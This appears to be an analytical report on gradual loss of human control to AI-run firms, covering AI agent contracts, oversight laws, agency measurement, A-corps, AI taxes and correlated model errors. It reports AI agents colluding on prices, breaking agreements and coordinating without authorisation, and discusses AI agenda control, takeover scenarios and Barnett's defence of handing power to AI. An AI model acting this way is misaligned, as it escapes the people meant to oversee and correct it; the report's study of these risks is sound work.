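AI agents have little experience making binding agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that language model agents negotiate and carry out themselves as largely unexplored. It develops ways for them to make such contracts and a test of whether self-interested agents then cooperate. The agents bargain over several resources at once, so some deals can help both sides, unlike splitting a dollar, where one agent can gain only at the other's expense. Enforcement matters because agents may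 break their agreements, as happened with the pricing agreements in the simulated vending businesses.

Enforcing a deal between AI systems also requires each side to know what the other's system will do. Davidson described how this could go wrong between countries. Each country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data for anything hidden before trusting it, but neither country would allow the inspection until someone had verified that the inspecting AI wouldn't pass its secrets home. The scenario *AI 2027* suggests a solution, in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one whose overriding goal is to enforce their treaty. But each side would still have to be sure that the other had added nothing of its own to the new system. Freight companies could check each other's systems more easily, because a court or an auditor could inspect both and keep their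 secrets.

A court might also forbid the deal. Two freight companies that agree to work more slowly will probably charge more, and their customers could reasonably call them a cartel. The agreement is good for the owners in the table, but the table doesn't include customers. A competition authority would have to decide whether the companies were protecting human oversight or their profits, and they could be doing both.

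Another difficulty is that some people may have weaker AI representatives than others. One commenter expected that if GPT-4 represented him and the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better model, his representative would be talked into whatever the government wanted. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't notice. Bargaining through a weaker representative can still be worthwhile. The freight agreement is worth $8 million in total, so if A's AI captured $7 million of that, B would still be $1 million better off than without a deal. But a representative that can't detect cheating may sign a contract that the other side doesn't intend to keep.

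An AI agent as good as everyone else's would also be useless to a person if it weren't loyal to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to design agents and make money from them, and say much depends on whether an agent works within a single platform or across several. An online store's free shopping assistant might be very capable but still have a reason not to mention a cheaper competitor. Interoperability, as Greenblatt proposed, could help if people could have someone they trust adapt a leading model.

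People who own nothing have a harder problem. Suppose a factory could earn an extra $50,000 a year by running at night, but the noise would disturb 100 households. If each household is willing and able to pay $1,000 a year for quiet, their representatives can offer $100,000 and the factory stays closed at night. If each can spare only $100, they can offer only $10,000 and the factory runs. Poor households might suffer just as much from the noise, but even a skilled negotiator couldn't offer more money than they have.

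If the law gave households a right to quiet, they would have something to bargain with, because the factory would have to buy their consent. Poor households that wanted at least $1,000 each would ask for $100,000 in total, and the factory would stay closed. So representatives for people without wealth need rights to bargain over, as well as good AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* mentions a version of this idea, in which workers hold property rights over the data used to train AI and an agent bargains for each of them. But those bargains would be with the workers' own employers, so they would not stop other firms from losing sales.

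One of Greenblatt's critics doubted that universal representatives would arrive in time. Before AI is very capable, large companies' legal teams will use it better than an ordinary worker can. By the time it is capable enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, the worker may already have lost her job and her influence. Someone would also have to pay for the representatives of people with no income and make sure those representatives served their clients. The critic imagined a government requiring every representative to put the law above its client's wishes. This would seem reasonable, but the government could then rewrite the law.

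## Could voters and governments notice the loss of control and reverse it?

A government that can rewrite the law can use it to put people back in charge. A company exists only because a state registers it. Courts can freeze its accounts, remove its directors and order the sale of its property, and police can enter a data centre and switch it off. Critch assumes that governments fall behind, which is how the firms in his stories escape these controls.

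Voters would probably notice that something was happening. Erdil and Barnett expected broad automation to be hard to miss because so many people would lose their jobs, and people without jobs can still vote. California will soon collect some evidence of these job losses and publish summaries. From 1 January 2027, employers there must say in their mass-layoff notices when automation is a substantial cause, and list the occupations, tasks and type of technology involved, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But people can lose control of a firm without a mass layoff. A firm would send no such notice if it didn't replace staff who left, or if it kept its managers but ignored them.

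In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the slow pace of the loss of control is a reason to worry less about it now. He says that in a coup or an AI takeover, people may recognise the danger only when it is too late and a powerful opponent is already resisting them, whereas a gradual loss would give them years to study the problem, with much better AI to help. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would also have a very strong reason to act. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

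Governments sometimes correct automated decisions, though often late. The Netherlands used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, this led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and helped bring down the government in 2021. Dutch ministers still answered to parliament, and the country could easily manage without the system. Either condition might fail in an economy dominated by AI-run firms.

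### A state that needs its citizens less

Governments depend on working people for much of their money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of national income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, taxes on labour can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and at most 9.5% when it receives 90%. In the second case, a government that wanted to maintain its spending would have to raise most of its revenue by taxing AI and its owners.

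Irwin and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to please its citizens. They give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and write that most people in these countries "live in abject poverty". That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average and the state spends oil money on public jobs and services. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, because many of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote their government out.

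Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. Its elections, courts and tax office were well established before companies found oil offshore in 1969. The state saves most of the oil money in a public fund and spends roughly what it expects the fund to earn. Today's rich democracies would also enter an automated economy with working institutions, which is a good reason to expect more of them to resemble Norway than Saudi Arabia. But strong institutions at the start don't guarantee that outcome, since Venezuela lost its democracy after holding competitive elections for four decades while its economy depended on oil.

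Norway also still needs its people. It taxes their wages and relies on them as nurses, engineers and soldiers, so a government that abandoned them would soon be in trouble. Full automation would remove that protection, which every oil state so far has had. Even the Saudi monarchy needs people for its police and army. If machines did that work too, a government could ignore a general strike and wouldn't have to fear soldiers refusing orders.

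Changes in the economy and the state could reinforce each other and weaken people's position. As AI-run firms grow, the government relies more on their taxes and less on voters. It then relaxes rules that the firms dislike, which lets them grow further. This can happen even if no one in government wants people to lose control, because each concession protects the next year's budget.

### Competition between countries, lobbying and dependence

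Countries that compete for AI-run firms have another reason to relax the rules. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies already shift patents and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and record their profits there. Suppose firms that earn $100 billion a year can choose where to report it. A country of a million people that taxes those profits at 2% collects $2,000 per inhabitant, so it gains even though larger countries lose far more. A country might similarly attract AI-run firms by not requiring human oversight.

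The firms still need customers, electricity, ports and land, and they can't move these to another country just by registering there. A large country or bloc can therefore regulate what firms do on its territory and bar those that don't comply from selling there. This is easier for the European Union than for a small state when the firm that runs its only factory threatens to leave.

Lobbying is harder to measure. Suppose a rule costs 50 firms $10 million each and is worth $50 each to 30 million people. The public gains $1.5 billion and the firms lose $500 million, but each firm will pay lawyers to fight the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending $50. In 2025, California lawmakers passed a bill that limited the use of AI in decisions about workers, despite what Law360 called "opposition from business groups", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Elletson (2025),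 *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, Newsom thought the bill was too broad, objected to notification duties for "even the most innocuous tools", and wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy rules worked. These are ordinary objections, and there is no public evidence that lobbying led to the veto.

Even a government that resists lobbying may hesitate to close firms that supply its people with food and power. In one version of Critch's scenario, a shutdown would have meant civil war. But a regulator seldom needs to close every firm at once. If 100 companies each deliver 1% of a country's food, it can suspend one of them for a month while the other 99 make up the difference. Firms can believe the threat of suspension because carrying it out would do the public little harm. A single dominant supplier would be much harder to punish. This advantage disappears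 if all the firms run the same faulty model, because the regulator then has to choose between leaving the fault in place and stopping every delivery. Newsom has signed an order to explore whether California should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, but a switch would be useful only if the state could bear the consequences of using it.

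### Measuring who decides

To correct a gradual loss of control, a government first has to detect it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to do so. Both work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and distinguish three ways in which people lose influence:

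- Human disenfranchisement removes people from the group that decides.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share of the decision.
- Agenda control lets AI choose which options people see, even if people cast all the votes.

Moon and Boudreaux base their measures on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and minimal if losing any single member would stop it from being decisive. They suggest tracking how many people and AI systems these minimal coalitions contain, how large they are, and how decisive power is distributed among coalitions.

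If a company's five-member investment committee decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people, after 2 leave | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |
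| 1 person and 4 AI systems | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The third AI member makes the largest difference, because the AI systems then no longer need any person's vote to win. They can win every vote if they agree, which is quite likely if they are copies of one model. Each replacement changes only one seat, so a company that judged them one at a time could easily miss when people lost their majority.

Counting voters would not detect agenda control. If AI reviews 40 possible investments and passes three to a committee of five people, the committee still has ten all-human coalitions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people never learn about the options that AI left out. The company could test for it by occasionally having someone search without AI and recording how often the committee prefers what that person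 finds.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This fits a world with one winner better than an economy of many AI-run firms. If a different AI system runs each of 100 firms, people may have no say in any decision even though no single coalition makes them all. To detect that outcome, a government would have to check who belongs to each firm's decisive coalition.

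Boudreaux also suggests watching simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI makes. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but like Anthropic's count of how often its staff stepped in, it can fall either because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because people miss more of them. A company can tell which is happening by planting bad recommendations and counting how many its managers catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

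RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models would affect human decisions in different settings. The published work is a mathematical model without measurements from real firms. Companies generally have no duty to report how often anyone overrules their software, so voters may know nothing about it, even if they know the unemployment rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Laws that keep a person involved

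Governments have passed some relevant laws and are considering others. Each addresses a different cause of lost control.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight duties in the EU | Passed, but not yet in application | Firms drop review to keep up with rivals |
| California's limits on firing by AI | Passed, starting in July 2027 | Managers let software decide who keeps a job |
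| Rule that directors must be human | In force in Delaware and elsewhere | No person answers for what a company does |
| Companies for AI agents | Proposal | Nobody can tell whose AI caused harm |
| Tax on AI use | Proposal | Public revenue falls as wages shrink |

The EU's AI Act has the broadest oversight duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Developers must also help those people stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

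These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Once the duties apply, every company selling in the EU will face them, so a careful firm will no longer lose business there to one that skips them.

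The rules require that a person be able to override the system, but someone who never does may still satisfy them. Whether regulators notice will depend largely on how they check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has taken a course, but only an experiment would reveal that the overseer approves nearly everything, as the engineers in the boiler example would if the screening system sent them the wrong repairs.

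The EU rules also apply only to listed uses, which don't include choosing suppliers, setting most prices or deciding which factories to build. The freight company described at the start of this report could hand all those decisions to AI and still comply, as long as it kept people involved in hiring drivers. The law was meant to protect individuals from bad decisions about them, not to keep people in charge of companies.

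California's new law has a similar purpose. Newsom signed a narrower version of the bill he had vetoed, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds misleading or can't confirm. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result.

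The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that a manager had read the software's score but relied on her own judgement. But once someone has shown that software played a part, the burden of proof is on the employer. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes two hours and costs $120, an employer saves money by skipping it whenever the chance of a penalty is below 24%. This calculation leaves out punitive damages and legal fees, which public prosecutors can also seek and which would worry a large employer much more.

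The bill lost several provisions on its way to the governor. The version vetoed a year earlier covered hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also dropped a worker's right to sue for damages, limited employees' access to data to a description of it, and added an exception for some defence and aerospace work. Unions can waive the protections in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic discrimination. The narrower law may well be more workable, but it is modest for a state whose legislature had already passed a broader one. It also has no effect on firms without employees, the kind of firm that accounts of gradual loss of control end with.

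Company law already requires many firms to have human directors. In Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, directors must be natural persons, which excludes AI systems and other companies. At least one person therefore has a legal duty to look after the company, and a court can hold that person responsible for neglecting it.

But directors don't have to run the business themselves, and they may rely in good faith on reports from staff and experts. It is unclear how far a court would let them rely on AI in the same way. One person can also sit on many boards. A director of 200 AI-run firms who works 2,000 hours a year can give each firm an average of ten hours. And a limited liability company, another common legal form, doesn't need a board at all. Legislators could close these gaps by limiting how many boards a person may join, or by reserving certain decisions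 for people, such as replacing the AI or selling most of the firm. These changes would help the rule preserve control, though a busy director could still sign whatever the AI recommended.

### Companies for AI agents

Even attentive directors can't take responsibility for what an AI did if nobody can tell whose it was. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no company admits to owning the one that approved the plan.

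Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, so investigators could trace each such action to a company and its human owner.

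The proposal is also meant to influence the AI systems directly. Whatever goals an agent has, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, and it would hold both through its A-corp. If the A-corp had to pay for the harm it caused, the AI manager would have a reason to avoid harm even if it didn't care about the law. It would also have a reason to share access to the A-corp's assets only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal them. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that control access badly to run out of money, so that the remaining ones have stable, coherent goals.

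This market selection would favour coherent goals, but not necessarily the owner's. An A-corp that used its profits to buy ever more computing power could be coherent, pay every fine and give its owner nothing. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their proposal, and it is a serious one. A-corps would make it easier to identify who is responsible for what AI does, but they would also give AI systems a standard legal way to control property. The effect on human control would depend largely on whether an owner could cancel the certificate at any time and recover the assets.

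The threat of losing assets may also deter less than it seems to. If one model manages 500 A-corps that all serve the same goal, it could let one break the law and go bankrupt while the other 499 keep operating. As with ordinary liability, the A-corp would pay only for harm that somebody could prove. Anonymous agents could also stay outside the system, which is why Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough.

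### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to address the loss of public revenue. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and produce, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The tax would add a percentage to the bill, so at 10%, $1 of AI use would bring the government $0.10. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, wherever the model ran. This would make the tax harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, and would give poorer countries without AI companies a share of the revenue.

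AI companies might underreport their token use to pay less tax. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts, first without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers never receives a bill for tokens, so there is no bill to add the tax to. Irwin and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research. It could become a large problem if downloadable models stay as close to the best proprietary models as Naam found them to be.

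The paper also discusses objections that the tax would discourage innovation, that the leading AI countries could veto it, and that taxing computation would work better than taxing tokens. For an economy of AI-run firms, though, the most important limitation is that the tax deliberately covers only final consumption and exempts AI services that one business sells to another. The exemption is a sensible way to avoid taxing the same product at every stage of production. But suppose people buy $1 trillion of AI services a year while firms buy $9 trillion from each other. A 10% tax then raises $100 billion, or 1% of all AI spending, and that percentage falls further as trade between firms grows relative to consumer spending.

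The exemption also weakens another aim of the tax, which is to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers. A freight company that replaced its dispatchers with AI would no longer pay payroll tax on them, and it would pay no token tax on the AI because it would be buying a business service. Irwin and colleagues restrict their proposal to the stage when people are still the main consumers. They say that if AI systems both produce and consume most goods, governments will have to tax AI capital directly. Davidson thinks that would be easy, and suggests taxing any income that AI systems earn for themselves at more than 50%.

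Revenue from AI taxes, like revenue from oil, wouldn't by itself give a government a reason to serve its citizens. A tax on what people buy is somewhat better because it gives the government an interest in people having money to spend, but that interest disappears if most of their money comes from the government. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to help citizens, which contradicts Davidson's advice to wait.

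### Acting now or later

Waiting to legislate has advantages. A law written in 2026 would be based on guesses about firms that don't exist yet, and could block useful AI for little benefit. The EU has already had to postpone rules it wrote a few years ago. Lawmakers who wait will know which industries have handed decisions to AI and whether this has harmed anyone.

But recovering control may get harder the longer people wait. Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems already in charge would have to agree to give power back, people may no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of organisations would be slow and expensive. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments also lose the ability to plan, because each visible crisis takes money and analysts away from slower problems. In Sahoo's simulation,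 people's ability to challenge AI decisions declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These numbers follow from assumptions in the equations and are not a forecast for any real government. The mechanism is plausible, though, because governments often cut spending on prevention when nothing has gone wrong recently.

A calculation shows when early action is worthwhile. Suppose a country hands its freight network to AI and could keep a reserve of trained human dispatchers for $10 billion over ten years. There is a one-in-ten chance that people will have to take the network back in that time. With the reserve, taking it back costs nothing more. Without it, taking it back costs $5 billion if enough former dispatchers are still around, but $500 billion in shortages and disruption if they aren't. The expected cost of having no reserve is therefore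 $0.5 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. The reserve is worth paying for if there is more than about a 19% chance that too few former dispatchers will be left.

Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations regularly test whether they could return decisions to people, and keep the staff and knowledge they would need to do so. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as infrastructure, the military and democratic government. These tests cost far less than a ban on AI management and would still be useful if Davidson turned out to be right.

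Davidson's argument also depends on people still minding the loss of control by then. In the scenario he sketched against his own view, people prefer flattering AI, gradually come to think it is fine for AI to use a growing share of the economy for its own purposes, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. These voters could still vote to change nothing, even with every measure that Moon and Boudreaux propose.

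A government can wait to set the rate of an AI tax until it knows how fast wages are falling, provided it still wants to tax the firms by then. Waiting to collect data is riskier, because the government can't find out later how often managers overruled their software in 2026. Any measure of that trend will start in the year somebody begins recording it.

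## Is an economy of many AI-run firms safer or better for people than a single winner?

Laws that keep people in charge of AI-run firms would work better if every country adopted them, but in a multipolar world nobody can force them to. A single power that could overrule all the others could demand human oversight everywhere, stop any race and close any firm. But it could also cancel elections, with no rival left to resist it.

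### Which disasters rivals can prevent

Rivals protect people by watching and resisting one another. A company that catches a competitor's AI falsifying safety records has a reason to publish the evidence. Customers can leave a firm that treats them badly, and countries can form an alliance against an aggressor. If one firm's AI has a serious fault, or its owner has cruel aims, most people can still rely on other firms, whereas under a single winner the same problem would affect everyone.

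Having several powers protects people only against disasters that the other powers can stop. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, through error or bad motives, and compare a single winner with five equally strong powers. With five, an attempt to conquer the world might succeed only if at least three went wrong, but an engineered virus could be released if just one did.

| Chance of disaster | Rivals can stop it (three of five must go wrong) | Rivals can't stop it (one is enough) |
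|---|---|---|
| Single winner | 10% | 10% |
| Five powers that go wrong independently | 0.9% | 41% |
| Five powers that always go wrong together | 10% | 10% |

With five independent powers instead of one, the conquest is less than a tenth as likely, but the virus is four times as likely. With 100 powers, the virus would be almost certain. Whether a multipolar world is safer therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous technologies favour the attacker, and nobody can confidently say how many of the technologies AI has yet to invent will do so.

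Gradual disempowerment is mostly a disaster that rival firms could stop, because if a fifth of all firms no longer answered to people, customers and governments could turn to the rest. But firms in the same industry compete under the same conditions, so whatever leads one to drop human review will probably lead the others to do the same. They may then go wrong at the same time, as in the last row, even if each uses a different AI system.

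### Races, expansion and a balance that may not last

A single winner could pause for ten years to check its AI systems without losing anything to a competitor, whereas each of five rivals would have to trust the other four to pause as well.

Critch also thought that competition might favour expansion. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he thinks several powers are more likely than a single one to cover the Earth with factories, because competition selects for whoever produces things fastest, though he accepts that a single power could do it too. In his fastest story, three automated organisations avoid a war by dividing the planet into sectors, but the deal does nothing for the people who live there. Each organisation fills its own sector with factories as quickly as it can, in case the others attack later.

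A single winner might want to grow as much as competing firms do, but nothing would force it to. With no rivals to limit what it did, it could be much more careful or much crueller than any competing firm could be. People who prefer many powers may reasonably want to avoid the worst of those possibilities, even if that means giving up the best.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a balance among many powers would be permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that a second technological breakthrough, some time after advanced AI arrived, could give one of the rival systems a decisive strategic advantage. He also suggested that the powers might unite by treaty, which could spare them wars and arms races. If he is right, a multipolar economy could be a stage on the way to a single winner, and it would matter how much influence people still had when it ended.

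A single winner could be an international body as well as a company or a dictator. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) uses the word "singleton" for a world with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, and notes that this need not be a world government. A treaty organisation that enforced a few rules about weapons and human oversight would qualify if no country could defy it. Thousands of firms could still compete under those rules.

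Within their own borders, democracies already combine many competing firms with a single authority. One legal system binds every firm, and voters can replace the government that enforces it. A world organisation on the same pattern could stop a race while leaving most decisions to others. But it would need enough force to overrule any country and a reliable way for people to remove whoever commanded that force, and no existing international body has both.

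### Would a thousand firms make a thousand independent decisions?

A market of 1,000 equal firms scores 0.001 on the Herfindahl index. If those firms all rent their AI from three equally popular suppliers, the suppliers' market scores 0.33, which competition authorities would call highly concentrated. A fault in one supplier's model could affect a third of the economy at once.

Even different suppliers' models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model sold by Google and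 another sold by the startup Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A firm that bought both to guard against either model's errors might have gained almost no protection.

Some of this agreement only shows that certain wrong answers are tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models, and still found more shared failures than chance would produce among 38 models on ten sets of questions. They also tested whether models that write alike share more failures, measuring similarity by how much a compression program could shorten two models' writing by processing it together, which reveals shared patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess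 agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. A buyer might therefore cut excess agreement by about half by choosing models that write differently, but this is a correlation, and the models were answering test questions, not running firms.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at financial decisions. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and measured the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If *N* traders each have a variance of σ² in this part of their decisions, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average decision is

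(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as traders join the market. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies ρ is a little under 0.5. A thousand traders would therefore cancel each other's deviations only about as well as two independent traders would.

The correlation was higher for more capable models, and whether models came from the same supplier made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The measure also counts sensible shared reactions, such as selling after bad news from analysts, along with errors.

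In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that such agreement could help or harm. When the AI traders received a fairly accurate signal of an asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. The researchers then showed every trader false commentary that said the signal was 25–30% too high and told them to use a lower estimate. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market whose traders bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in each market used the same model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. Human traders might also have believed the false commentary.

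Shared errors also weaken two protections that rivals are supposed to provide. The first is the chance to go elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were no doubt poor candidates whom human recruiters would also have rejected, but anyone the models misjudged had few other places to try.

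The other is rivals' ability to catch each other's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from an Australian research organisation, warns that people can easily mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. An auditor's AI could then miss the same faults as the firm's own, like the boiler company's screening system.

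Different AI systems can still provide useful protection against each other's errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs for a missile-defence task and ran the 48 that passed an entry test on a million cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. But when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. The agents used at most 23 different models, so this result is weak evidence about a thousand copies of one model.

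The experiment repeats one from 1986, in which 27 human programmers who couldn't communicate also made many of the same mistakes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to state that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. People who run firms also follow the same fashions and believe the same rumours. AI-run firms should be compared with firms run by people, but most of the studies of language models described here don't include that comparison.

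Firms can also fail together because they depend on the same services. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points to the few companies that supply cloud computing and models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, adds that a supplier might abruptly withdraw a popular model, changing the risks of many businesses at once. Such shared failures could undermine the compulsory insurance that might otherwise make firms pay for the damage they cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays out about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the firms fail together, it pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion about once a century. Few insurers could survive that, and the victims would go unpaid.

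The longer firms rely on similar AI systems, the harder it may be to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial firms whose staff lose skill as they depend on AI. Once the staff's judgement has deteriorated, firms have less reason to return to it, so a level of AI use that would not have made them act alike in the first place can be enough to keep them acting alike.

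AI agents may also act together deliberately. The simulated vending agents agreed on prices with their competitors, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated without authorisation during an evaluation in July 2026. Testing each agent alone would not reveal such behaviour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. They were writing about agents inside one organisation, where somebody can inspect them all, but perhaps nobody could inspect all the agents across a thousand firms.

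An economy of many AI-run firms therefore protects people less than one might expect from the number of firms. If the firms use a few similar models, the economy comes closer to the case in the last row of the table, where five powers are as dangerous as one. Unlike a single winner, though, the firms would have different owners and legal duties, so after a shared failure some of them could switch models, and a government could order the others to do the same.

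### Would a peaceful handover be bad?

So far, this comparison has treated people's loss of power as a harm. Matthew Barnett, one of the economists behind the forecast of broad automation, argues that losing power peacefully need not be harmful. He thinks people will probably lose power to AI even under strict regulation. People with a strong loyalty to the human species will naturally dislike this. But if sophisticated AI systems with their own goals have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, Barnett sees them as humanity's heirs, and parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will run the world.

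Barnett makes his case with the same history that Millidge used to show that owners can lose their dominance. An eighteenth-century aristocrat could have tried to hold back industry to preserve his class's power, but he could also profit personally from a factory or a railway, and many aristocrats did. Over time, Barnett says, they came to care more about other people's well-being than about keeping their rank. He expects people to benefit from AI in a similar way, to widen their moral concern to include it, and perhaps to join it by uploading their minds to computers. He admits that this view is extremely unpopular.

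One critic replied that anyone can approve of losing power by deciding to value whoever takes it. The critic joked that Barnett could happily hand over everything he owned if he put the critic first in his moral concern. The joke is a little unfair, because Barnett includes AI systems on the grounds that they may be the kind of being whose interests matter, a reason that would not apply to a thief. A harder reply to answer is that whoever takes over will probably be pleased about it, but people need to know whether the new rulers will care about them.

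The comparison with children also leaves out a lot. Parents know that their children can feel joy and pain, spend years teaching them, and usually die before their children inherit. AI systems would take over while people were still alive and needed food and housing. A peaceful transition would rule out conquest, but firms could still lawfully outbid people for land. Barnett's argument therefore defends relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

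The economist Robin Hanson is also fairly relaxed about a competitive future without people at its centre. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", software copies of particular human brains. Anyone can copy a good worker, so wages fall to roughly what it costs to run one, and most ems spend most of their waking hours working. Biological people can no longer earn a living, though those who own enough property can live well. Hanson mainly wanted to forecast this world rather than recommend it, but he asks readers not to condemn it merely because it is strange, since our ancestors would have found much of modern life repellent. He expects typical ems to find their lives worth living.

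Hanson's ems are copies of human minds, so it is natural to assume they have feelings. The AI systems that run firms today are not copies of anyone, and nobody knows whether they experience anything. A person could accept everything in Hanson's book and still be horrified by an economy in which those systems replaced people.

### A rich economy with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition could produce an immensely rich economy with nobody to benefit from it. In his scenario, people upload their minds and then start hiring programs to do things they used to do themselves. One person stops doing arithmetic because a specialised program does it better. Later she hires programs for language, and finally for deciding what to do with her life. People who keep these abilities for themselves are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and they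 lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually, the economy might consist of programs that work very well together, although none of them is conscious.

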